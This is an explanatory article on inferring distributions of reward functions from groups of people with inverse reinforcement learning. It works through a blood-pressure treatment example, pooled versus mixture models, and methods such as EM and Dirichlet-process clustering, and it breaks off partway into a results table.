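# Inferring a distribution of reward functions from several groups of people

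## How a reward function is inferred from one expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a person's goals from their behaviour. An IRL method takes recorded behaviour and returns a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number, on the assumption that the person wants the largest possible total. Engineers use IRL when they cannot write down the goal of a task but can record somebody doing it well. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early application in which researchers inferred how an expert helicopter operator traded off 24 features of a flight, then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Other researchers use IRL to learn about the goals themselves. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse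 and Abate, 2024) relates IRL to revealed preferences in economics, where people's choices are the evidence for what they want.

The standard methods model one expert with one reward function. A hospital's records, however, mix the decisions of doctors and patients, who may weigh side effects, cost and survival differently. Data from managers and employees, or from people of different cultures, may also reflect different goals. Inferring a distribution of reward functions from such data means estimating how goals vary between people and between groups. The methods for doing this build on the single-expert case.

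### A treatment decision as a Markov decision process

IRL usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of a series of decisions over time. For example, a doctor might see a patient with high blood pressure once a month. The *state* s is the patient's blood pressure at a visit, either high or normal. The *action* a is the dose the doctor prescribes, either standard or strong. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action. Suppose the strong dose brings normal pressure at the next visit with probability 0.9 and the standard dose with probability 0.5, whatever the pressure was before.

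A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *reward function* R(s,a) gives the doctor's numerical reward for taking action a in state s. A *discount factor* γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t visits away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a good result at next month's visit counts nine tenths as much as the same result today.

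These pieces determine Q\*(s,a), the total discounted reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q\* in every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for such a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding a reward function for which a given behaviour is optimal, when the states, actions and transition probabilities are known. They treated the case in which the whole policy is known and the more realistic one in which the analyst has only a finite set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

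Behaviour cloning skips the reward and copies the doctor's choices directly. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents IRL as the alternative that generalises better. If a new drug changes the odds of success, a copied policy is out of date, but a reward function can still be used to compute what the doctor would want to do.

### Features and weights

An unrestricted reward function has a separate number for every state and action, far too many to estimate from a few records. The common remedy, which Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopted, is to write the reward as a weighted sum of known features:

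R(s,a) = w · φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

Each feature φ measures something that the person might care about, and each weight w is the reward that one unit of it adds. In the example, let φ₁ be 1 when the pressure is normal and 0 otherwise. Let φ₂ be 1 when the doctor prescribes the strong dose and 0 otherwise, to represent its side effects. Weights of w = (5, −1) describe a doctor for whom one month of normal pressure is worth the side effects of five strong prescriptions. A weight means little except in comparison with other weights. It also depends on which features are listed. If the doctor worries about the price of the strong dose but no feature represents price, the inferred w₂ becomes more negative, which looks like greater concern about side effects.

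The strong dose raises the chance of normal pressure next month by 0.4, and discounting turns this into 0.36. In both states, therefore,

Q\*(s, strong) − Q\*(s, standard) = w₂ + 0.36w₁.

For w = (5, −1), the difference is 0.8 in favour of the strong dose. The difference would favour the standard dose if the reward for a normal month were less than about 2.8 times the penalty for a strong prescription.

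### From choices to weights

If the doctor always took the better action, the records would show only on which side of 2.8 the exchange rate lies. Real choices vary, and most methods make use of the variation through Boltzmann choice, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in their value:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ\*(s,a′))

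The number β sets how consistent the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action rises toward 1. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) interprets β as the analyst's confidence in the expert's ability to choose high-value actions. With β = 1 and w = (5, −1), the doctor prescribes the strong dose at 69% of visits.

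The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps. Suppose the doctor chose the strong dose at seven visits out of ten. Under w = (5, −1), the probability of that particular record is 0.69⁷ × 0.31³, or about 0.0022. Under w = (2, −1), which describes a doctor who values normal pressure less, the strong dose has probability 0.43 and the same record has probability about 0.0005. The record is therefore more than four times as likely under (5, −1). Maximum-likelihood estimation finds the weights, among all possible ones, that make the record most likely.

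Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a closely related model from another direction. They looked for a probability distribution over whole paths that produces, on average, the same feature counts as the demonstrations. Many distributions do. Out of these they took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. Where actions have certain outcomes, it gives a path ζ a probability proportional to exp(w · f(ζ)), where f(ζ) adds up the features along the path. Fitting the weights then comes down to a loop:

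1. Count how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations.
2. With the current weights, work backwards from the end of the task to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to get how often the model visits each state.
3. Turn the visits into expected feature counts and subtract them from the observed ones. The result is the gradient of the log-likelihood.
4. Move the weights along the gradient, and repeat until the counts match.

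Suppose the doctor prescribes the strong dose in 70 of 100 visits, and blood pressure is normal in 78. With both weights at zero, the model chooses each dose half of the time, which gives 50 strong prescriptions and about 70 normal readings. The observed counts are higher by 20 and 8, so both weights rise in that proportion until the counts match. The loop ends with a positive weight on the strong dose, even if the doctor dislikes prescribing it. The computation is correct, but the data are consistent with both this answer and the true one, for reasons explained below.

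Applying Boltzmann choice to whole paths gives different predictions from applying it to single actions when some choices lead to more branches than others. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The path model gives each route a third of the traffic. The action model splits the traffic evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets half. On the trips of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Modelling preferences at all therefore improved the match several times more than choosing between the two models did. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues also had to assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour, which suits a road network better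 than a hospital ward. Later work replaced the path model with maximum causal entropy, which again gives a Boltzmann rule for each action, with a modified "soft" Q-function in place of Q\*.

### A posterior over weights

Both procedures return a single vector of weights, and ten visits are thin evidence for a single vector. Ramachandran and Amir therefore treated the expert's actions as evidence in Bayes' rule:

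P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | w) × P(w)

The prior P(w) is what the analyst believes before seeing any data. Ramachandran and Amir gave each state its own reward and proposed several priors: a uniform one for an analyst with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplacian one where most states probably matter little, and a Beta distribution for planning tasks in which a few goal states carry high reward. The posterior has no convenient formula, so they sampled from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts at a random reward function, proposes a small change, updates the policy if it is no longer optimal, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on how plausible the new reward function is relative to the current one. Together, the reward functions the walk visits approximate the posterior. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the same goal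 but uses a different sampler.

A system can act on such a posterior by following the optimal policy for the average reward function, rather than picking one sample. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy minimises the expected loss. In their tests on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. The experts in these tests were simulated agents, so the result is a check on the algorithm more than evidence about people.

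### Comparisons as a second source of data

People can also reveal a reward function by judging behaviour that they did not produce. An analyst shows someone two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. The usual model of the answer is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann choice between two options:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

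Here R(A) is the total reward along A. The model's prediction depends only on the difference in total reward between A and B. Suppose both records show six months on the standard dose, with four normal months in A and three in B. For the doctor with w = (5, −1), ignoring the discount, the totals differ by 5, so the model gives the doctor a 99% chance of preferring A.

Demonstrations and comparisons can both be used to infer the same reward function if each is treated as a choice. A comparison is a choice between two options, and a demonstration is a choice from all the behaviour that was possible. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) takes this framework from earlier work and extends it. In its experiments, which used synthetic feedback, combining demonstrations and comparisons often worked better than using only one of them.

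### Why one expert's reward stays ambiguous

A longer record of the expert's behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward function but cannot eliminate it, because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour.

A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, so optimality alone cannot rule it out. Ng and Russell recognised this problem at the outset and suggested heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. Assuming Boltzmann choice also helps, because a doctor with zero reward would then pick each dose half of the time. A record of 70 strong prescriptions in 100 visits is more than three thousand times as probable under w = (5, −1) as under zero reward.

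Potential-based shaping is harder to get rid of. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit the result that this never alters the set of optimal policies to a 1999 paper by Ng and others. The reason is that the added terms cancel along any path: what the person gains on entering a state, the person pays back on leaving it. All that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect.

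In the example, let Φ be 5 for normal pressure and 0 for high pressure. After averaging over the next state, the weights (5, −1) become (0, 0.8), plus a constant that the doctor collects at every visit. The new weights describe a doctor who does not care about blood pressure and likes prescribing strong doses. The difference w₂ + 0.36w₁ is still 0.8, so the doctor still prescribes the strong dose at 69% of visits. Demonstrations from this clinic therefore determine only this combination of the weights. A Bayesian posterior over the weights forms a ridge, which narrows with more data, but the doctor's estimated position along it depends only on the prior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the known results to very general state and action spaces. For a fixed environment, entropy-regularised IRL can identify a reward only up to shaping and up to changes in places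 that the optimal policy never reaches.

Other evidence can distinguish the two doctors. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity. In a clinic where the strong dose works with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the doctor who cares about blood pressure would prescribe it at 59% of visits, while the indifferent doctor would still prescribe it at 69%. Asking each doctor to choose between the two six-month records would also distinguish them, because the indifferent doctor would be equally likely to choose either.

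Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the data cannot distinguish a doctor with weights (5, −1) and β = 1 from one with weights (10, −2) and β = 0.5. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, either setting β to 1 or giving the weight vector a fixed length. This is harmless for one person, but larger weights in another person's reward function are not evidence of stronger feelings.

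How much the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Abbeel and Ng showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. Arora and Doshi accordingly advise against measuring error by the distance between two reward functions and prefer to compare how well the resulting policies perform. Matching the expert's performance is enough for imitation in a fixed setting, but not for finding out whether the doctor cares about blood pressure, or whether two doctors care about it equally.

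### One reward function for all the data

Every method above also assumes that a single reward function produced all the data. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of driving from 25 drivers and fitted one set of weights, which they called the drivers' "collective utility function". This is a pooled reward, meaning a single reward function fitted to everyone's data as if one person had produced it. The weights predicted routes well, but we can't tell from them whether the drivers agreed about motorways and left turns.

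Suppose a hospital's records show that doctors prescribed the strong dose at 70% of visits. Ten doctors who each prescribe it seven times in ten would produce that figure, and so would seven doctors who always prescribe it and three who never do. The reward function inferred from the pooled records is the same in both cases, because pooling discards which doctor wrote each prescription.

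## What a distribution over reward functions means

If a hospital records who made each decision, an analyst can estimate how goals differ from person to person. Researchers call the result a distribution over reward functions, but they also use the phrase for two other things easily confused with it.

In this invented example, an illness has an aggressive treatment and a gentle one. Let Δ be a person's reward for the aggressive treatment minus their reward for the gentle one. People fall into two types, and everyone of the same type shares a reward function. For type A, who are 70% of people, Δ is 1, a mild preference for the aggressive treatment. For type B, the other 30%, Δ is −4, perhaps because the side effects would stop them from working. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 for everyone, type A chooses the aggressive treatment 73% of the time and type B chooses it 2% of the time.

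### Three meanings

When a new patient arrives, the hospital does not know her type. If she chooses the gentle treatment, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.61 that she is type B. If she makes the same choice again, the probability rises to 0.85. The hospital is uncertain about one person, who has a single reward function, and observing more of her choices would reduce that uncertainty. The posterior that Ramachandran and Amir sample from also represents uncertainty about a single reward function.

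The 70:30 split is a population distribution of rewards. It describes real differences between people, so no amount of data will reduce it to a single reward function. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) make a similar point in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their method estimates a spread of scores for each option, and they stress that it need not vanish even with infinite data, because it comes from "hidden context", such as who gave the answer.

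The hospital may also be unsure about the split between types. Suppose it knew the types of ten people for certain, and seven were type A. Starting from a uniform prior, it would assign 95% probability to the share of type A being between 39% and 89%. With 700 out of 1,000, the range would be 67% to 73%. This is uncertainty about the population distribution, and it shrinks as the hospital studies more people. Asking the same ten people more questions would not help, because the hospital already knows their types.

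Mixing up these meanings leads to bad decisions. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe an assistant that must book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. At least one of these sources is misleading. They therefore want a broad distribution over Alice's true reward function that includes compromises between time and money, so that the assistant checks with her before booking. If the two wishes came from two travellers instead, asking would only confirm that they disagree, and a compromise flight might suit neither.

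A population distribution also has to keep each person's preferences together. Suppose 70% of people are type A, who score the aggressive treatment 1 and the gentle one 0, and 30% are type B, who score them 0 and 4. If an analyst kept only a separate distribution of scores for each treatment and drew the two scores independently, 49% of the resulting population would prefer the aggressive treatment and 21% would be indifferent. In the real population, 70% prefer the aggressive treatment and nobody is indifferent. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) raises this objection to methods that output one distribution per option, including Siththaranjan and colleagues', because they discard the information that the same person made several judgements.

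### The general model

A model of a population needs one more layer than a model of a single expert. For group g, person i and that person's recorded decisions Dᵢ, it assumes

F_g ~ H

wᵢ ~ F_g

Dᵢ ~ P(D | wᵢ)

Here H is the analyst's prior over possible population distributions, F_g is the distribution of weights in group g, and wᵢ is one person's weight vector. The last line is the earlier single-expert model, usually Boltzmann choice. After seeing the data, the analyst has a posterior over each wᵢ, an estimate of F_g, and a posterior over F_g that shows how reliable that estimate is.

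Nobody observes wᵢ directly, so the likelihood of a person's record averages over all the weights the person might have:

P(Dᵢ | F_g) = ∫ P(Dᵢ | w) dF_g(w)

For each possible w, the analyst calculates the probability of the person's whole record given w, then weights it by how common w is in the group. If there are only a few types, the integral becomes a sum over types. The group's likelihood is the product of its members' likelihoods.

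Because the integral covers a whole record, the model predicts that one person's choices resemble each other. The probability that a randomly chosen person picks the aggressive treatment twice is 0.7 × 0.731² + 0.3 × 0.018², or 37%. The probability that two randomly chosen people both pick it is 0.517², or 27%. A pooled model predicts 27% in both cases. An analyst can detect stable differences between people only because of the gap between 37% and 27%.

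Statisticians call the same construction mixed logit when they use it for ordinary choice data. The integral often has no exact formula, so statisticians usually approximate it by simulating many draws from the distribution and averaging the choice probabilities, as the SAS documentation page *Mixed Logit Model* describes.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) brought this kind of model to IRL, for demonstrations that might come from one expert with different tasks or from different experts with different preferences. Each demonstration has its own reward function and its own consistency β, both drawn from distributions that the method estimates. The paper's simplest algorithm takes a candidate population distribution, draws a reward function and a β for every demonstration, and weights the candidate by how well the draws explain the behaviour.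 In simulations with one 50-step demonstration per task, the model's results improved as the number of tasks grew, while a version that assumed one common reward function slowly got worse. The test favoured the model, because the simulated rewards came from a hierarchy like the one it assumes.

### Variation between groups and within them

Given a population distribution, an analyst can ask how much of the variation lies between groups. For a single weight, or for Δ, the total variance splits exactly:

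total variance = Σ_g p_g(μ_g − μ)² + Σ_g p_g σ_g²

where p_g is group g's share of the population, μ_g and σ_g² are its mean and variance, and μ is the overall mean. The first sum is the variance between groups and the second the variance within them.

Suppose that half of the people in the treatment example are doctors and half are patients, and that type A makes up 90% of the doctors and 50% of the patients. The mean of Δ is then 0.5 among doctors and −1.5 among patients. The total variance of Δ is 5.25, of which 1 is between the groups and 4.25 is within them, so knowing someone's role removes only 19% of the variance. On average, doctors prefer the aggressive treatment and patients prefer the gentle one, but half of the patients also prefer the aggressive treatment.

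Siththaranjan and colleagues use a related measure that needs no group labels. It compares how much average scores vary between options with how much the scores for a single option vary. They applied it to comparisons of chatbot answers, some labelled for which answer was more helpful and others for which was less harmful. Differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variance in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two sets were combined, so the measure can show the effect of mixing two standards of judgement. The remaining variance also includes raters' own inconsistency and anything else that the data leave out, so it doesn't measure disagreement alone.

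### Labelled or discovered groups, types or continuous variation

An analyst who wants to compare doctors with patients, and knows each person's role, can estimate a separate distribution of reward functions for each role. If the role labels are missing or seem irrelevant, the analyst can treat group membership as a hidden variable. *MiCRo* (2025) does this for preferences over chatbot responses, using a mixture of Bradley–Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt.

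Groups inferred from the data need not match people's roles. Types A and B both occur among doctors and among patients, so even a method that identified the types perfectly would not separate doctors from patients. Finding groups also requires more than one decision per person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which studies reward learning from many users, points out that unlabelled users cannot be clustered if each may supply only one comparison.

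The modeler must also choose the shape of F_g. A model with a few types treats everyone within a type as identical, even if their trade-offs differ slightly. A continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian over weights, lets everyone differ a little. The wrong shape can mislead even when its mean and variance are right. For example, a Gaussian with the true mean and variance of Δ, −0.5 and 5.25, implies that 41% of people prefer the aggressive treatment, when 70% do. Its density also peaks at Δ = −0.5, where there is nobody.

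Existing IRL methods make these decisions differently. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf estimate a separate reward function for each trajectory under a common prior, without trying to group similar ones. Other methods sort trajectories into a known number of clusters. Choi and Kim's 2012 method uses a Dirichlet process mixture, which does not fix the number of types in advance. A model can also combine labels and types, as in the doctors and patients example above, where each role has its own proportions of the same two types.

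### What a pooled reward function measures

Suppose an analyst ignores all this and fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices between the two treatments. Type A chooses the aggressive treatment with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 and type B with probability 1/(1 + e⁴) = 0.018. The overall share is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

The pooled reward difference is whatever value reproduces this share:

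ln(0.517 / 0.483) ≈ 0.07

The average reward difference is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5

So the pooled reward function puts the aggressive treatment slightly ahead, although it is worse on average. A larger sample would not correct this, because 51.7% is already the exact share of choices for the aggressive treatment in the population. The pooled figure also implies that each person is close to indifferent and chooses the aggressive treatment about half of the time, when the real rates are 73% for one type and 2% for the other. A system that maximised the pooled reward function would give everyone the aggressive treatment, which would lower the reward of each person of type B by 4.

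This happens because a choice carries little information about how strong a strong preference is. If type B disliked the aggressive treatment ten times as much, with Δ = −40, the average would fall to −11.3, but the share of choices for the aggressive treatment would only fall from 51.7% to 51.2%, and the pooled difference would still be positive. This is less of a problem for a single person, since many repeated comparisons would recover that person's rewards up to a constant, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* observes. With a mixed population, the fit goes wrong because it treats differences between users as "noise surrounding an agreed-upon ranking", as *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) puts it.

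Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when there are more than two options and unlimited comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, the pooled reward function ranks the options by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to the others. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) contrasts this ranking with a ranking by average utility. Real systems only approximate the Borda ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that they are trained on few of the possible comparisons and must fit a restricted family of reward functions.

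Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A small inconvenience to the majority outweighs a large benefit to the minority, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. They also show that majority voting only partly explains the problem, because in some populations the majority prefers the option that is better on average in every pair, yet the pooled reward function still ranks two options in the wrong order.

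The average may not always be the better target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging also requires a unit of reward to mean the same for everyone. People's choices can't be used to confirm this, because larger rewards and greater consistency affect choices in the same way. If type B were four times as consistent as type A, a true difference of −1 for type B would produce the same choices, and the average would be +0.4.

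### When one reward function is enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward function ranks options by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each, and a mild technical condition holds. A person is then as likely to lean toward one option, relative to the average, as toward the other. This isn't true in the treatment example, where 70% of people are 1.5 above the average difference and 30% are 3.5 below it.

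In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) prove a similar guarantee for learning from demonstrations. They assume a common weight vector w\* and use it to judge the result. Teacher i has weights wᵢ = w\* + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is a random deviation, and acts optimally for those weights. The learner sees one trajectory from each teacher and looks for a policy whose average feature counts match those of the trajectories, as the algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Ziebart and colleagues do.

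Their argument goes by way of a simple benchmark, a policy that picks one teacher at random and imitates that teacher throughout. Since reward is linear in the features, any policy with matching feature counts earns about as much as the benchmark. To be within ε of it with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ 72 m ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

teachers, where m is the number of features, provided that the trajectories are long enough. For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 212,000 teachers with 43 steps each. Nothing in this part of the argument requires the teachers to be like-minded.

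Like-mindedness matters for the claim that the benchmark is any good. Teacher i's policy is at least as good as the optimal policy for w\* when wᵢ is the judge. It can therefore be worse under w\* only because of the deviation ηᵢ, and the expected loss is at most

(2m / (1 − γ)) × E[√(average of ηᵢₖ² over the m features)]

If the deviations are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the loss grows at most in proportion to mσ. This bound guarantees a near-optimal policy only when the deviations are small.

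Simulations in the full version of the paper are consistent with this. Noothigattu and colleagues gave 50 simulated teachers the task of crossing a room to fetch a bottle of milk, soothing crying babies on the way without disturbing the others. The learner earned almost exactly as much as the benchmark, with far fewer teachers than the formula requires. But when σ rose from 0.5 to 1, the benchmark's total reward dropped from 3.93 to 0.39. The largest true weight was 1, so at σ = 1 the deviations were as large as the weights on the goals the teachers shared.

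We can apply the theorem to the treatment example by setting w\* to the average difference, −0.5, and using a single feature that is 1 for the aggressive treatment and 0 for the gentle one. The deviations are then 1.5 for type A and −3.5 for type B.

| Assumption | Treatment example |
|---|---|
| Rewards are linear in known features; the features and w\* are bounded | Holds |
| Deviations are independent from person to person, and very large ones are rare | Holds, as the only values are 1.5 and −3.5 |
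| A person's deviations on different features are independent | Holds for one feature, but usually fails for several, because a person's type fixes all the weights together |
| Each teacher acts optimally for their own reward function | Fails under Bradley–Terry choice, where type A picks the gentle treatment 27% of the time |
| Deviations are small, which the theorem needs to be informative | Fails, as they are three and seven times the size of w\* |

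The last row shows the most serious problem. The bound on the expected loss for a single decision is 4.2, but choosing the wrong treatment loses only 0.5 under w\*, so the bound holds whichever treatment is chosen. If everyone acted optimally, the benchmark would choose the aggressive treatment 70% of the time and lose 0.35 on average, compared with 0.25 for tossing a coin.

For any continuous distribution of independent deviations, Noothigattu and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which each action is best for exactly a third of the teachers, whichever of the three is best under w\*. In the worst case, therefore, no algorithm can beat the benchmark, even with unlimited data. Modelling the deviations can help when the best action is identifiable. In simulations with a single state and Gaussian deviations of known size, a method that fitted the whole distribution of teachers'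 choices found the best action even in settings where most teachers chose a different one.

All of this assumes that a common w\* exists and that departures from it are errors. Noothigattu and colleagues defend the assumption with the philosopher John Rawls's comparison of morality to grammar, in which people share the same rules but apply them imperfectly. They exclude "wildly divergent" reward functions because an aggregate of those may not represent coherent behaviour. The analogy may suit doctors who agree on the goal of a treatment and sometimes misjudge a case. It suits type B badly if the side effects really would make these people lose their jobs, because then their dislike of the aggressive treatment is not a mistake, and the average of −0.5 is nobody's goal.

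## Finding groups whose members share a reward function

The people in the treatment example have no common goal that a pooled reward function could describe, but they fall into two types, and people of the same type share a goal. If the hospital could sort its records by type, it could run ordinary IRL on each type's records. But sorting them requires knowing each type's reward function, and estimating those reward functions requires knowing who belongs to which type.

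A mixture model can infer group membership and reward functions together. It assumes K types, where type k makes up a share ρₖ of the population and has reward weights wₖ. The analyst observes each person's decisions but not their type.

### Alternating between membership and rewards

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) fitted such a model in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* using expectation-maximisation (EM), a general statistical method for problems in which one variable is missing from the data. The analyst chooses K, starts with random shares and weights, and then repeats two steps.

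The expectation step holds the shares and weights fixed and computes the probability that person i, with record Dᵢ, belongs to type k:

zᵢₖ = ρₖ P(Dᵢ | wₖ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ P(Dᵢ | wⱼ)

This is Bayes' rule, with the current shares as the prior and the single-expert likelihood for each record.

The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed and updates the shares and weights for N people:

ρₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢₖ

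wₖ = the w that maximises Σᵢ zᵢₖ log P(Dᵢ | w)

The second update is maximum-likelihood IRL for a single expert, but with each record weighted by the probability that it belongs to the type. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven single-expert methods for this update, and the two based on maximum likelihood worked best.

Suppose the current estimates for the treatment example are the true ones, with Δ = 1 for type A, Δ = −4 for type B, and shares of 0.7 and 0.3. For a patient who has chosen the gentle treatment once, the expectation step repeats the earlier calculation and gives type A a probability of

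0.7 × 0.269 / (0.7 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.982) = 0.39

After a second gentle choice, the probability that she is type A is 0.15. In the maximisation step, her record counts as 0.15 of a person towards type A's reward function and 0.85 towards type B's. With only two treatments to choose from, the new Δ for each type is ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the weighted share of aggressive choices for that type.

In practice, EM starts from wrong estimates, such as Δ = 0.5 and Δ = −0.5 with equal shares. With a very large sample of people who each make three choices, one round moves the two values to 0.90 and −0.79. Further rounds bring them to 1 and −4, and the first type's share to 70%.

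Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assigned types to trajectories rather than to people, because the same driver may be careful one day and in a hurry the next. A hospital that wants to group people by type has to combine each person's decisions into one record.

They tested the method on two small problems. One was a 5 × 5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal, where one expert avoided the puddles and another ignored them. EM separated the two experts using 12 unlabelled paths. One path could have come from either expert, and EM assigned a probability of 0.3 to its having come from the one who avoided puddles. They had set the number of clusters, K, to 5, and the five clusters contained two distinct policies and three copies.

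In the second problem, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, which combined hitting or avoiding other cars with leaving or staying on the road. The learner then saw a new sample of one style and had to drive well by that style's standards. EM learned more from the earlier drives than a method that treated them all as one expert's, and it also did better than a method that used only the new sample. Because one person acted out all four styles, they probably differed more than the habits of four ordinary drivers would.

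### Same goal, different actions

People with the same reward function can act differently in different settings. The doctor with weights (5, −1) prescribes the strong dose at 69% of visits. In a clinic where the dose works with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, a doctor with the same weights would prescribe it at 37% of visits. A method that compared prescription rates would put these two doctors in different groups. EM can put them in the same group if the analyst supplies each clinic's transition probabilities, because it calculates how a doctor with weights wₖ would act in each clinic.

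But EM cannot separate reward functions that lead to the same choices. Given only the first clinic's records, it would assign this doctor to the same type as the one who merely likes prescribing strong doses.

Inferring a reward function for each person separately and then clustering the weights can group people wrongly, for two reasons. First, one person's record is often too short to give reliable weights, as Choi and Kim (2012) argue in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*. Second, even with long records, two people with identical goals can be assigned very different weights that explain their choices equally well. A mixture model avoids the second problem because it compares how well each type's reward function predicts a person's record.

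In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) argue for clustering behaviour first and inferring rewards afterwards. They criticise a family of neural-network methods that learn the clusters and the rewards together. These methods need the number of clusters in advance, and when one fails it is hard to tell whether the clustering or the reward learning went wrong. Adding a new kind of behaviour also requires retraining the whole model.

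Their alternative, CoMI-IRL, trains a neural network to summarise each trajectory as a vector, so that similar trajectories lie close together. It links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, looks for densely connected groups in the resulting graph, and runs ordinary IRL on each group. Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on 3, 6 and 12 kinds of behaviour without specifying the number in advance. They report better clusters and better rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL, one of the joint methods.

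Mone and colleagues count different strategies for the same task as different modes of behaviour, each with its own reward function. This is reasonable for a robot that should be able to reproduce all the strategies, but it works less well for comparing people's goals. Two doctors who want the same thing for different patients could end up in separate clusters, and running IRL within each cluster would not group them together.

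### Letting the data set the number of types

EM needs a value for K, the number of types, but a hospital rarely knows how many types of patient it has. Choi and Kim replaced the fixed K with a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings that allows any number of types. Given everyone else's types, the prior probability that a person belongs to an existing type is proportional to nₖ, the number of others already in it. The probability of a new type is proportional to a constant α, which the analyst sets. Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process, after customers who tend to join fuller tables.

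Choi and Kim's algorithm samples from the posterior over groupings and reward functions. For each record in turn, it draws a candidate type from the prior just described. If the candidate is a new type, the algorithm also draws a reward function for it from a prior over rewards. It then moves the record to the candidate type with probability

min{1, P(Dᵢ | candidate reward) / P(Dᵢ | current reward)}

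It then makes a small change to each type's reward function, guided by the gradient of the posterior, and accepts or rejects that change too.

Suppose nine patients are in type A, α is 1, and a tenth patient, currently also in type A, has chosen the gentle treatment four times. The algorithm proposes a new type for her with probability 1/10. Those four choices have probability 0.0052 under type A. If the new type's reward function has Δ = −4, they have probability 0.93, and she certainly moves. If it has Δ = 2, they are even less likely than under type A, and she moves with probability 4%. The algorithm thus keeps trying new types, and those that explain a patient's choices tend to last.

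The model can also add a new type after the analysis. It gives a new patient a probability of α/(α + N) of having a reward function that none of the previous N people had, whereas EM can only use the K types it already has.

Choi and Kim compared their method with EM in a simulated highway task. Three artificial drivers differed in speed, preferred lane and attitude to collisions, and each supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The loss in the table is how much reward a driver would lose, measured by the driver's own reward function, by following the policy that is optimal for the inferred one. The figures are averages over ten datasets.

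| Method | Loss | Types found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward function for each trajectory | 0.52 | not applicable |
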